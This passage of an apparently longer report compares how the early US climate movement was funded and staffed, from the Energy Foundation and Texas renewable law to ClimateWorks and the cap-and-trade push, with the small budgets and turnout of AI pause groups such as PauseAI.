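# Funding and staffing of the early climate movement compared with AI pause activism

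## How money and staff in a movement are counted

Climate advocacy and AI pause activism both ask governments to restrain a powerful industry because of harm that lies mostly in the future. Climate advocacy in the United States took shape in the late 1980s. Scientists, lawyers and lobbyists did the work at first, and about twenty years later the movement could also organize large street protests. AI pause activism dates from 2023. Its supporters want to halt development of the most advanced AI systems, usually through an international treaty, until people know how to control them.

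The AI marches have been small. More than 300 people marched in London in February 2026, and hundreds did so again that November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on the agency AFP, put the crowd outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 14 November at about 150. Crowd counts are unreliable, and a Russian report, Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*, gave about 1,000 for what appears to be the same November march in London. Even 1,000 is far below the hundreds of thousands that organizers counted in a single city at the largest climate marches of 2014 and 2019.

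Protests for an AI pause may have been small because hardly anyone has paid for organizing. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI, an international network of volunteers with a small staff, has run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, and they argue that funding is the bottleneck. Their piece is an appeal to donors, which gives them a reason to argue this, but they could still be right. If climate groups of the same age had several times the money, small crowds would tell us little about how many people would turn out for a pause. Events could also explain turnout. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that two people attended the group's first protest in 2023. Tens of thousands signed up within days in September 2026, and Miller credited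 a researcher's public warning that AI could kill everyone.

The climate side of the comparison starts with established environmental organizations, such as the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which employed experts to work on laws and regulations. Part of their money came through regranters, which take money from large funders and pass it on as grants. The main regranters are the Energy Foundation (1991) and ClimateWorks (2008). Groups that set out to mobilize the public on climate came later. In 2007 the writer Bill McKibben and a few young graduates of Middlebury College ran Step It Up, a day of local rallies, and then started 350.org. 1Sky, a coalition that pressed for federal climate law, also began in 2007. The Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign put lawyers and local organizers to work on closing coal plants. The Sunrise Movement, a youth organization,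 launched in 2017 and became famous in 2018 for a sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office. Since 2019, the Climate Emergency Fund has made grants for disruptive protest, meaning nonviolent action that interrupts normal activity, often at the risk of arrest.

An AI pause group is an organization whose main public demand is a halt or pause in the development of the most advanced AI systems. PauseAI and PauseAI US both qualify, but they are separate bodies with different leaders, so "PauseAI's budget" could refer to either. Stop the AI Race, founded by Michaël Trazzi, asks the US and Chinese governments for a treaty. Irreplaceable is harder to classify. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and labor unions launched it in August 2026 to press for federal AI legislation in general, but its October walkout in 50 US cities demanded a freeze, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay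 Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Pull The Plug, the British group that published *Let People Control AI*, falls outside the definition because it wants regulation and democratic oversight, and its complaints range from copyright to data centers.

### Insider policy work and mobilization

Insider policy work is research, drafting, litigation, lobbying and expert advice aimed directly at officials and companies. Mobilization is recruiting, training and turning out members of the public to put pressure on decision makers. The sociologist Debra Minkoff (1995) makes a similar distinction in her work on African American organizations, between institutional advocacy, which uses routine channels, and social protest, which goes outside them. Her categories depend on the means used, so a campaign that gets 5,000 voters to write to their representatives would count as advocacy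 because it uses a routine channel. Here it counts as mobilization because the pressure comes from the public.

The definitions can be hard to apply to a payroll. For example, a hypothetical group with a budget of $400,000 might pay a lobbyist $120,000, a field organizer $80,000 and a communications officer $100,000, and spend the remaining $100,000 on rent, accounting and insurance. The communications officer might write briefings for legislators' staff in the morning and emails calling people to a rally in the afternoon.

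| Where the communications officer goes | Insider policy work | Mobilization | Mobilization as share of salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lobbyist | $220,000 | $80,000 | 27% |
| Half to each | $170,000 | $130,000 | 43% |
| With the organizer | $120,000 | $180,000 | 60% |

The share of spending that went to grassroots organizing ranges from about a quarter to well over half, depending on how one person's job is described. Including overhead in the total lowers that range to between 20% and 45%. A published figure for this share therefore means little unless the reader knows how shared staff and rent were counted.

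Some groups also fill more than one role in a movement. Da Rui and Fournes use four roles described by the strategist Bill Moyer. They call PauseAI a "change agent" because it organizes the public, and they call policy organizations such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute "reformers" because they brief politicians. They add that PauseAI sometimes briefs politicians too, when this is easy to do.

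### Where the figures come from

The best source for US groups is Form 990, the annual tax return of a nonprofit, which shows revenue, spending, number of employees and top salaries. It divides spending into programs, management and fundraising, so it does not separate spending on lobbyists from spending on organizers. Its lobbying schedule is of limited help because the tax definition of lobbying excludes most research and expert advice but includes emails that ask the public to call Congress about a bill.

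The headline figures on Form 990 can mislead. The employee line counts everyone who drew a wage during the calendar year, so a group with ten posts and high turnover can report fifteen employees. Revenue can swing from year to year because a group normally records a multi-year grant in the year it is promised. A three-year pledge of $3 million therefore raises revenue in the first year and adds none in the next two. Groups with receipts of $50,000 or less usually file only an electronic postcard with no budget on it, and many protest groups start at about that size. Returns also arrive late, up to about ten months after the year closes. The AI groups' own statements are so far the only source for their 2026 spending, and a group registered only abroad generally files no Form 990.

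Grant databases count the same money from the donor's side, and their totals depend on how each grant is labeled. General support for a large environmental organization may not appear under "climate", even though part of it pays for climate work. The databases omit most gifts from individuals, and they list a gift made through a donor-advised fund (a charitable account that a financial institution or community foundation manages for a donor) under the manager's name.

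Groups' own statements are more recent and often the only evidence for the first years. They come mostly from fundraising appeals and anniversary reports, where groups can use a low total to suggest thrift or a high one to suggest momentum. It may also be unclear which entities a total covers. The $600,000 figure, for example, excludes PauseAI US.

New groups often have no accounts of their own because they begin under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status. The sponsor's tax return combines the project's income and payroll with those of dozens of others. A historian who starts from a group's first Form 990 can therefore miss the first year or two of spending, when the group relies on seed funding, the first grants and gifts that let it plan, launch and hire before it has a donor base.

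Regranting inflates funding totals when the same money is counted twice. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a regranter, which keeps $1 million for its own staff and passes $9 million to campaign groups. Adding up all the grants gives $19 million, though the foundation gave only $10 million. Climate totals are especially prone to this double counting because so much of the money moved through the Energy Foundation and ClimateWorks.

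Many US advocacy groups consist of two legal entities. A 501(c)(3) takes tax-deductible gifts and may lobby only within limits. An affiliated 501(c)(4) may lobby without that limit, but its donors get no deduction. The two often share an office and staff, with one reimbursing the other. Adding their tax returns together can therefore count the same salary twice, while using only one return can leave out the other entity's money and staff.

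None of these sources include volunteers. Forty volunteers who each give five hours a week do as much work as five full-time employees, so two groups with identical accounts can differ greatly in what they can do. This difference is likely to be largest among protest groups. The political scientist Jo Freeman argues that interest groups run on money and hired professionals, whereas movements have little money, get it erratically and depend mainly on people. National accounts are also a poor guide to local activity. Pamela Oliver and Mark Furman found that in the John Birch Society, a right-wing American organization, local chapters needed activists while the national office needed donors, and strength at one level did not easily produce strength at the other.

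### Rules for the comparison

Amounts from different years appear in 2025 dollars when they are compared. Based on the US consumer price index, $1 in 2009 is worth roughly $1.50 in 2025, and $1 in 2017 is worth roughly $1.30. Amounts that appear alone are not adjusted for inflation and are given with their year.

Each fiscal year here is named after the calendar year in which it ends. The tax authorities name it after the year in which it begins, so the same return can appear under two different years. Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a group could do in a given year because of the multi-year grants described above. Money that passes through a regranter is counted once, under the organization that finally spends it.

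This report counts paid staff, meaning employees and long-term contractors, in full-time equivalents, so two half-time organizers count as one. Where a source gives only a headcount, the report uses that number, which probably overstates the staff. It counts volunteers and people on stipends separately. A group's age matters as much as its size, so a three-year-old AI group should be compared with 350.org or Sunrise at the same age, not at their peaks.

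### What money does to a movement

Into the 1970s the leading American theories explained movements mainly by grievances: people grow discontented, come to share a belief about the cause, and then act. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) proposed to give grievances less weight. They were willing to suppose, quoting two earlier sociologists, that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to supply a movement with supporters. On that view, a movement depends on whether somebody gathers the money and labor to organize it. Their argument builds on a problem that the economist Mancur Olson posed in 1965. Everyone gains from a successful movement, including those who stayed at home, so few individuals will contribute to it on their own. An organization can change that by making it easier to take part or by rewarding those who do.

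They give the example of Medicare, the US health insurance program for the elderly. Older people had long needed help with medical bills, but they began lobbying for the program in groups only after a bill was before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that the elderly were not complaining. A lobbying group that the labor federation AFL-CIO had created then organized them.

The theory distinguishes a movement's adherents, who believe in its goals, from its constituents, who give it time or money. Telling a pollster that AI companies should pause makes someone an adherent, and spending an evening phoning strangers about the next march makes them a constituent. The September sign-ups in Britain fall somewhere between the two. The theory predicts that turnout for the AI groups will stay low while they have many adherents and few organizers, and will rise when someone pays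 for organizers.

McCarthy and Zald qualified this prediction themselves, noting that organizations funded mainly by sympathizers who do not stand to benefit directly tend to use few of their supporters for labor. Such organizations become professional bodies with a staff and a mailing list. A movement can therefore have a large budget and few people at its protests, and the size of the budget matters less than how much of it pays for organizers.

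Some evidence also counts against treating the theory as a law. Pamela Oliver, who compiled the University of Wisconsin's *Soc 924* reading list, judges some of the 1977 hypotheses "clearly wrong" and others quite useful. The list also includes Marshall Ganz's 2000 study of farm labor in California between 1959 and 1966, where the United Farm Workers succeeded and a better-funded rival failed. Ganz attributed the difference to the United Farm Workers' leaders, who had better information, stronger motivation and more skill at adapting their strategy.

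McCarthy and Zald thought that outside funding helped produce the Black protest of the 1960s. J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested this in 1986 by comparing newspaper data on protests with data on grants. *Organizational Issues* (2014), Oliver's lecture notes at the University of Wisconsin, reports their finding that outside money followed protest. The money favored moderate organizations, increasingly so after the mid-1960s, and declined after 1973, once disruption had died down. Jenkins and Eckert use the term "channeling" for the way foundation money that follows protest steers a movement toward professional, moderate organizations.

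The Ford Foundation increased the share of its domestic program money that went to grants relating to African Americans from 2.5% in 1965 to 40% in 1970, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The National Urban League, which worked on jobs, training and housing, received far more than any other civil rights group. Ford also gave $475,000 in 1967 (more than $4 million in 2025 dollars) to the Cleveland chapter of the more militant Congress of Racial Equality. A staff paper from that year described the aim for such groups as "rational, goal-oriented programs of constructive action".

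Channeling can mean that funders choose groups that were already moderate, or that their money changes what a group does. The first process is well documented, including for environmental groups, but the second has weaker evidence. Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues (2017), in *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement*, examined grants from 1961 to 2000 and found that foundations favored older organizations and those that avoided protest, and that over half of all grants went to the top 20 recipients. In the Niskanen Center interview *How philanthropy diverts social movements*, the scholar Erica Kohl-Arenas describes foundations that took an interest in California's farm workers but explicitly would not support strikes, boycotts or picket lines.

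It is harder to establish whether the funded groups themselves changed. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that grants pushed organizations in a moderate direction. But according to the University of Wisconsin notes, some grants went to militant groups, apparently to help them, and the funding did not seem to divert the movement as a whole from its Black Power agenda.

If resource mobilization theory is right about the AI groups, salaries for organizers should come before the crowds, whereas channeling theory implies that crowds come first and that most of the money that follows goes to policy organizations that may never have marched. Herbert Haines found something like the second pattern in civil rights funding, where militancy by radical groups raised the income of moderate ones. In that case, a protest group can attract money to its cause but receive almost none of it. To tell which theory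 fits, researchers need the dates of grants and hires as well as their size, and the dates are hardest to recover for the first small gifts.

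## Climate funding before 2007 and its preference for policy expertise

American foundations funded climate work for more than twenty years before the first large climate marches, and most of the early money went to researchers, lawyers and policy specialists. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a New York family foundation separate from the larger Rockefeller Foundation, began making climate grants in 1984. *Sustainable Development Program Review, 2005–2010* (Northrop and Bailey, 2010), written by two members of the fund's staff, puts the fund's climate grants from 1984 to 1992 at less than $1 million in total. Much of this early work brought experts together to establish what climate scientists agreed on and to get policymakers to take it up.

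The Fund also paid for some of the first meetings of climate advocates. In 1989 environmental groups founded the Climate Action Network to coordinate their work on international negotiations. Established foundations such as Ford and Rockefeller supported the network, according to *Do Philanthropists Actually Love the Planet?* (Morena, 2018). These funders believed that governments could reach a deal that benefited everyone if they had the right international institutions and enough information. They helped set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and the 1992 UN climate convention.

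The Fund next sought a protocol to that convention, which negotiators adopted at Kyoto in 1997. The protocol committed industrialized countries to cut their emissions by an average of 5.2% from 1990 levels. Between 1995 and 1997, fewer than ten US foundations supported this effort, and together they gave less than $4 million, including $700,000 from the Fund.

Some of the money before Kyoto paid for publicity. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund lists grants to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the National Environmental Trust and others, which ran campaigns in national newspapers and on television and radio and sent prominent experts on speaking tours. The campaigns targeted decision makers, business leaders and "concerned citizens". Little of this would count as mobilization, because presenting experts to citizens falls short of recruiting them.

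The Fund has given two different assessments of Kyoto. Northrop and Bailey say its media work there helped the negotiations, and that Vice President Al Gore made an unplanned trip to announce US support for a target. The Fund's history describes the summit as an enormous setback because the United States then rejected the result. Several important donors left the climate field. The Fund stayed and increasingly supported governors and mayors who were drawing up their own climate plans.

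| Period | Rockefeller Brothers Fund, climate work | Average per year in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1992 | under $1 million | under $0.35 million |
| 1995–1997 | $0.7 million | about $0.5 million |
| Six years from 1998 | $10 million | about $3 million |
| 2005–2010 | $38.5 million | about $10 million |

The right-hand column uses consumer prices from the middle of each period. The last row includes grants to 1Sky and 350.org. Even after the increase that followed Kyoto, one of the earliest and most persistent climate funders spent only about $3 million a year in today's money.

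### The Energy Foundation

Far more money went into electricity policy. In 1991 the MacArthur Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Rockefeller Foundation created the Energy Foundation as a regranter. The Rockefeller Foundation puts the commitment at $100 million over ten years, or $10 million a year, which is more than seven times what all the Kyoto funders together gave annually. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Energy Foundation* puts the foundation's later grantmaking at about $80 million a year, spread over some 500 groups.

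The year-by-year record for the 1990s is patchy. The MacArthur Foundation describes its founding investment as $50 million, but the grants in its *Energy Foundation* profile begin in 1996. They include $13.5 million in 1996 for three years, $29.5 million in 1999 for six years and $12 million in 2005 for three years, all for general operations. Spread over their terms, these three grants provided between $4 million and $5 million a year. The profile's stated total for 1983 to 2015 equals the sum of the grants from 1996 onward, so either the founding money is missing or some of it appears under later dates. In the second case, adding the $50 million to the listed grants would count that part twice.

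The funders chose electricity for practical reasons. Pew entered the field in 1990 and saw almost no chance of federal action on global warming. Electric utilities were the country's largest industrial source of greenhouse gases, and states regulated them through public utility commissions. A commission works somewhat like a court. A utility files a plan or a request to raise its rates, other parties submit testimony, lawyers question the experts, and the commissioners decide. Many states had also adopted integrated resource planning, which required utilities to compare the cost of a new power plant with alternatives such as paying customers to use less electricity. An environmental group with a good economist and a good lawyer could win such a case without any public following. Stokes (2020) writes in *Short Circuiting Policy* that advocates of efficiency and renewable energy were often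 winning in these proceedings until states began to deregulate electricity.

According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Evaluation* (2004), Pew and the Energy Foundation together chose to target the rules that utilities operate under, and built a network of groups to work on them. Within five years, Pew was supporting 19 groups active in 37 states. Pew says these groups played an important part in getting utilities to invest $9.6 billion in energy-saving programs. When states turned to deregulation in the mid-1990s, the two funders redirected the whole network to secure money and legal requirements for clean energy under the new rules.

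In 1999 Pew set this second effort a goal of reducing projected carbon emissions from electricity by 48 million metric tons by 2010, then divided that goal into narrower objectives with targets for 2002.

| Objective | Target for 2002 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding for energy efficiency in the states | over $700 million a year | $830 million in 2001 |
| New renewable generation that states required | 6.5 million megawatt-hours | about 8 million |
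| New renewable generation that customers chose to buy | 7.5 million megawatt-hours | about 3 million |
| Federal matching funds for state efficiency programs | $1.75 billion a year | Pew changed its aims when federal legislation stalled |

Pew's staff carried out this assessment. Grantees supplied most of the figures, and Pew checked only some of them. Pew also conceded that some states would probably have funded efficiency programs anyway, though it thought they would have spent less. Even so, few protest campaigns could have given a board of trustees a comparable table.

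Morena describes a wider shift toward this kind of grantmaking among climate funders in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as newer foundations built on technology and finance fortunes entered the field. Funders called it "strategic" philanthropy. They agreed on priorities, supervised their grantees more closely and pooled money in what Morena calls "pass-through" foundations, including the Energy Foundation. These foundations directed the money to a limited number of projects in the industries and places where emissions could fall most. The Energy Foundation had worked in much this way since 1991, so part of the shift was the spread of an existing method.

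He objects that such an arrangement concentrates power. Groups save work by making one application instead of three, but a group the regranter turns down may have few other places to apply. Groups with a different strategy lose out, and those that get the money are reluctant to criticize its source. Eric Heitz, co-founder of the Energy Foundation, remembers the relationship differently. He told Stokes, in *How Can Foundations Change Public Policy?*, that the foundation did not pretend it could tell grantees what to do and created a forum where they could debate. Grantees did argue hard, especially in California, about whether to seek surcharges on electricity bills, a right for customers to buy clean power, or legal quotas for renewable energy. But the foundation had picked the participants and the subject, so its grantees could be free to disagree while groups with no interest in electricity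 policy got nothing.

### Why foundations preferred experts

Tax law gave foundations one reason to prefer this kind of work. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 penalizes private foundations that lobby or earmark grants for lobbying, and the USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy reports that foundations appear to have pulled back from public policy right after it passed. However, the tax definition of lobbying covers only legislation, so it excludes testimony before a utility commission. Many charities also opt into a spending test that lets them use no more than a quarter of their lobbying allowance to urge the public to contact legislators. A foundation could therefore pay for an expert witness at little legal risk, whereas a grantee's letter-writing campaign for a bill would count against this tighter limit. Where Pew's objectives involved legislation, it said that its money had supported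 public education, research and other activities that were not lobbying.

The tax rules do not fully explain the preference, though, because foundations could legally have funded more mobilization than they did. The rules do not limit training organizers or holding rallies that take no position on a bill, and a foundation can give a charity general support without directing how the charity uses it.

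Measurement and the role of trustees probably reinforced each other. Pew's board approved the 1999 strategy, and a program officer can defend a strategy to a board more easily with megawatt-hours than with attendance at meetings. There is less direct evidence about what trustees wanted. Morena argues that the large climate funders considered themselves neutral and saw climate change as a solvable problem that called for pragmatic, bipartisan answers. Nisbet (2018) likewise finds in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* that they defined it mainly as a pollution problem that a price on carbon could solve. Economists and lawyers are obvious hires for such a problem. Morena also says these funders wanted to preserve the existing economic order. That is harder to establish from their grants, since a funder with no attachment to markets might also have paid for expert testimony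 if it seemed to work.

The Kyoto talks also favored policy expertise, because delegates were negotiating a legal text and the advocates who followed them needed to understand it. Morena (2020), in *The climate brokers*, argues that foundations consistently tried to reconcile the international process with US positions. That work required people whom both sides would talk to. Funders could have concluded from the US rejection that a treaty needs public pressure at home, and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund did begin to reexamine grassroots organizing after 1997. But most of the work that Northrop and Bailey describe from those years was with governors, mayors and European governments.

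### The Texas renewable energy law

Texas is the strongest counterexample to the idea that foundations in this period paid only for expertise. In 1999 the state, then under Governor George W. Bush, passed a law to open its electricity market to competition. The law included a renewable portfolio standard, which required electricity suppliers to get a set amount of power from renewable sources by a given date. Stokes, who traced the law's origins through interviews and archives, credits the Energy Foundation with a large part in it. The Stanford Social Innovation Review summarizes her paper, which she presented in 2017.

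In her account, renewable energy had little state or federal support in the early 1990s, several years before the bill, and advocates did not know which policy would help it most. The Energy Foundation regularly brought its grantees together to compare ideas and work out which states might be open to them. The portfolio standard, then a new idea, came out of these discussions with strong backing. The foundation also kept funding the same groups for years, so they were in place when Texas took up deregulation.

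In Texas the foundation supported the Environmental Defense Fund, which worked as an insider, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization that worked from the outside. The Environmental Defense Fund's staff then worked by region instead of by issue, so they knew the Texas politicians whose support they needed, and they had the technical knowledge to help shape the policy. Public Citizen identified legislators whose votes might change, collected petition signatures at natural foods stores and visited legislators' offices to persuade them that voters cared about renewable energy and would remember it at the next election. Stokes concludes that the environmental provisions would have failed without the foundation's long-term funding of both groups.

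*A Look Behind the Texas Renewable Portfolio Standard* (Hurlbut 2008) explains the same result differently. Hurlbut had been an economist at the Texas utility commission and led staff work on the rules implementing the standard. In his account, it mattered most that the standard was part of the deregulation bill, which the state's leaders already wanted. The standard would probably have failed by itself, but he says its inclusion in the bill was "never really in doubt". His evidence for that phrase is an email a former commission chairman sent him eight years later, and people who were close to a success may well remember it as more certain than it was.

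Hurlbut also gives much of the credit to opinion polls that the state's utilities had commissioned, and *Book Excerpt* (Galbraith and Price, 2013) traces the start of Texas wind power to them. According to their account in the Texas Tribune (2013), the utilities polled a representative sample of customers, brought them together for a day or two, gave them information that a diverse advisory group had checked, and polled them again. Organizers paid for babysitters. Customers strongly favored renewable power and seemed willing to pay slightly more for it, and political leaders took the results seriously. In McCarthy and Zald's terms, the polls measured the number of adherents without requiring anyone to become a constituent. An insider took part here too, as Karl Rábago, a former utility commissioner, attended for the Environmental Defense Fund.

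The two explanations are partly compatible. Deregulation was controversial, and Hurlbut himself reports that the renewable goal won over major environmental groups whose support the state's leaders wanted. Those leaders had a reason to offer the groups something only if their support was worth having, and the Energy Foundation had helped pay for the groups' strength. Public Citizen, however, testified against the deregulation bill at a hearing in February 1999, so it was not simply applying outside pressure as part of a joint campaign to pass the bill. It could oppose deregulation and still press for a renewable requirement without contradiction, and its opposition may have made the support of other environmental groups more valuable.

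The evidence for the insider's contribution is therefore better than the evidence for the outsider's. The Stanford article does not include how much money each group received, how many people signed the petitions or which legislators changed their votes. In Texas, a charitable regranter supported grassroots pressure as well as expertise and was satisfied with the result, but it is unclear whether the law would have passed if the Environmental Defense Fund had been the only grantee.

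The case may also not apply well elsewhere. The standard was a small part of a much larger bill, and it required only 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity by 2009 in a state with 76,000 megawatts of total capacity. Texas reached that level in 2005. When advocates tried to raise the requirement that year, without a larger bill to attach it to, opponents added a provision that weakened it, and the advocates had to accept the provision or lose everything else. They got the provision repealed in 2007, again by linking renewable energy to issues already on the legislature's agenda. A later chapter of Stokes's book, *A Direct Line to Legislators and Regulators*, describes how fossil fuel companies and industrial users of electricity then blocked further reforms, with one industry lobbyist reportedly working from a desk in a key senator's office.

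A better test would compare states where the Energy Foundation funded both grassroots groups and experts with similar states where it funded only experts. This may be possible, because most states eventually adopted a renewable portfolio standard. Stokes says the foundation funded grassroots groups from the beginning and treated them as equals in its network. She presents this as unusual, since environmental funders generally favored large technical organizations.

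### Mobilization before 2007

Some climate groups could mobilize people before 2007, but they were small and had little money. In 2005 the Rockefeller Brothers Fund decided that Congress would pass a climate law only if most of the people calling for one came from outside the environmental movement. Its staff looked for groups to support among businesses, evangelicals, farmers, labor, veterans and young people. They found only a few, most of them "small and underfunded", and learned that other climate donors rarely funded advocacy outside the environmental community.

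The youth groups came closest to mobilization as defined here. The Energy Action Coalition, which student and youth environmental groups formed in 2004, linked campaigns on many campuses and later received money from the Fund. A campus group needs very little money, because its members volunteer and the university usually provides rooms and sometimes a small budget from student fees. But its most experienced members graduate every spring, so a network of such groups needs at least a few paid staff to continue from year to year.

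Small state organizations that worked on climate all year, such as the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, founded in Maryland in 2002, had to raise money for salaries from local donors and modest grants. Public Citizen's campaigners in Texas were better placed because they belonged to a national organization with other sources of income and also had support from the Energy Foundation.

A rally in Texas also shows roughly how many people such groups could turn out against a clear local target. The power company TXU planned to build eleven coal plants in the state, and the governor had agreed to speed up their permits. In February 2007, about 2,000 people rallied against the plants at the state capitol, according to a Waco newspaper that Hurlbut cites. Later that month, investors negotiating to buy the company agreed to cancel eight of the eleven plants.

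## Design to Win, ClimateWorks and the cap-and-trade campaign, 2007–2010

Six months after the Texas rally, six foundations had a plan for spending several times as much on climate as American philanthropy then spent. The Hewlett, Packard, Doris Duke, Joyce, Oak and Energy foundations had paid California Environmental Associates, a San Francisco consulting firm, to work out where grants could prevent the most emissions. The resulting report, *Design to Win* (2007), drew on existing emissions models and advice from more than 150 experts. It set a goal of cutting annual greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 by 30 billion tons, about half of what the world would otherwise emit, to keep warming below 2°C.

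The consultants estimated that existing technology could deliver about 25 billion of those tons, and used three filters to choose what foundations should work on. They gave priority to preventing "lock-in", meaning new coal plants, factories and buildings that would go on emitting for decades. They also compared costs, and left out many mid-priced efficiency measures that businesses would adopt anyway once carbon had a price. Finally, they concentrated on the United States, the European Union, China and India, which together accounted for nearly half of the possible reductions, and on the forests of the Amazon, Congo and Indonesia. The remaining measures could cut emissions by about 11 billion tons a year.

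| Area | Reductions in 2030, billion tons a year | Annual funding needed, 2007 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2.9 | $75–100 million |
| Buildings | 2.3 | $120–140 million |
| Forestry | 2.0 | $10–20 million |
| Industry | 1.8 | $130–150 million |
| Transport | 1.6 | $100–130 million |
| Carbon policy | no separate estimate | $90–120 million |
| Total | about 11 | $525–660 million |

The firm also interviewed officials at 28 foundations and found about $210 million a year in climate giving, of which about $177 million went to the measures on its list. In 2025 dollars, it proposed raising that $177 million from $275 million a year to between $820 million and $1 billion, which would triple the funding or slightly more. These figures treat the range in Design to Win's table as the new total, as Philanthropy Roundtable does. The table is inconsistent with the summary, in which the firm asks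 for about $600 million in "additional" funding. That would bring the total to nearly $780 million in 2007 dollars.

### The public's place in the plan

This budget has no line for mobilization. To win a federal climate law, the consultants recommended that foundations help develop model policies, pay for analysis of bills and build broad coalitions. Their only recommendation involving the general public was to "educate voters, the media and legislators about the tradeoffs". The plan treats voters as an audience and does not propose recruiting or training them. It comes closest to mobilization in recommending coalitions to oppose permits for new coal plants in the United States and Europe, since such fights often involve local residents.

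This was partly because the consultants thought the United States and Europe were going to put a price on carbon, and that only when and how were undecided. If a law was coming anyway, it made sense for foundations to spend their money on making it a good one, which is a job for economists and lawyers. The consultants warned that badly designed carbon policies could be "the worst lock-in of all". Their confidence was understandable in 2007, when Congress was considering several climate bills and some large companies had begun asking for a law.

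Measuring success in tons of emissions prevented per dollar also favored expert work. The plan lists seven earlier philanthropic investments with their estimated returns. A program to make China's thousand largest industrial firms more efficient cost $1.2 million and prevented about 507 tons per dollar. The campaign against new coal plants in the United States, which probably relied most on local opposition, cost $16 million and prevented 17 tons per dollar, the lowest return on the list.

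These estimates are based on input from the Energy Foundation, one of the plan's sponsors, and they credit philanthropy with reductions that governments and companies helped bring about. They also omit a campaign's lasting effects. A volunteer who learns to organize against one coal plant may help stop another five years later, but no one can quantify that when the grant is made.

### ClimateWorks

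In 2008 the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations launched ClimateWorks to carry out the plan. Hewlett pledged $100 million a year for five years, which its *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions* describes as the largest single grant in the foundation's history. Packard gave $40 million to $60 million a year, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. The three founders committed more than $1.1 billion in total (about $1.6 billion in 2025 dollars), some of which went directly to organizations affiliated with ClimateWorks. Philanthropy Roundtable names Ford, Rockefeller, Kresge and Moore among the foundations that helped set ClimateWorks up, but ClimateWorks Foundation's *2011 Annual Report* lists these four as additional donors.

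Hewlett's five-year, $500 million pledge makes climate giving in 2008 look larger than it was. Osuri's *Charities Warm to Climate* cites the Foundation Center, which tracks grants, as finding that US foundations gave $240 million for climate work in 2007 and $897 million in 2008. The 2008 figure includes the whole pledge. Spreading the pledge evenly over five years lowers that figure to $497 million, which is still about twice the 2007 level. Foundations other than Hewlett increased their climate giving by 45%.

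The people who had commissioned the plan also helped run the new organization. Hal Harvey, who had led the Energy Foundation and then directed Hewlett's environment program, sat on the steering committee for *Design to Win* before becoming chief executive of ClimateWorks. Under him, ClimateWorks paid the consulting firm McKinsey nearly $45 million, mainly to develop a strategy for cutting emissions, according to *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020). The Rockefeller Brothers Fund spent less than that on all its climate work from 2005 to 2010.

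McKinsey and ClimateWorks drew up a grid, which staff called the "Sudoku", with a row for each region and a column for each economic sector. Each square showed how many tons of emissions could be avoided there. The 2011 version showed possible reductions in 2030 of 9.6 billion tons for China and 3.6 billion tons for the United States.

The money then moved through two kinds of organization. Regional foundations, staffed mostly by people who knew the politics of their own country, made grants to local groups. The Energy Foundation did this in the United States and China, and the European Climate Foundation in Europe. Expert networks each worked on one sector across many countries, and many of their staff were former regulators. One of these networks, the International Council on Clean Transportation, analyzed the cost of more efficient cars for the US market and then adapted the analysis for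 Europe. The European Climate Foundation used the adapted analysis to answer the car industry's claim that better fuel efficiency would cost too much. In 2012 the European Commission proposed mandatory emissions limits for new cars.

ClimateWorks made about $93 million in grants in 2009, $121 million in 2010 and $128 million in 2011. In 2011, $83 million went to the regional programs, $29 million to the expert networks, and $15 million to climate policy, research and other work. The Energy Foundation received more than $54 million, over 40% of the total.

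Few people handled these sums. ClimateWorks was still recruiting its first senior staff in October 2008, according to SourceWatch's *Climate Works Foundation*. Its 2011 report, published in 2012, lists 40 staff members, whose jobs included research, program management, fundraising, communications and accounting. None had the title of organizer. Hewlett's staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell that Hewlett paid ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation to choose grantees on its behalf because it had few program officers of its own (GiveWell's notes, *A conversation about climate change at the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation*, 2013).

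### The campaign for a federal cap

*Design to Win* had named a US climate law as one of its main policy goals, and by 2009 Congress was close to passing one. The Waxman-Markey bill, named after its House sponsors, aimed to use cap and trade to cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions and issues permits up to that limit, which it lowers over time. A company must hold a permit for every ton it emits. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply can sell their spare permits to companies that cannot. The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212.

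Much of the bill followed proposals from the United States Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of large companies and environmental organizations formed in January 2007. Its founders included the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council, General Electric and Duke Energy. The companies wanted predictable rules and a say in how the government would distribute permits, many of which the bill gave away in the early years. The environmental organizations wanted a binding limit and expected business support to win votes they could not win alone.

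USCAP did almost entirely insider policy work. Its cost is hard to isolate because it relied heavily on its members' own lobbyists and policy experts, whose salaries appear in the members' accounts. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council each spent roughly $100 million a year at the time, but that money also paid for work on oceans, wildlife, toxic chemicals and much else.

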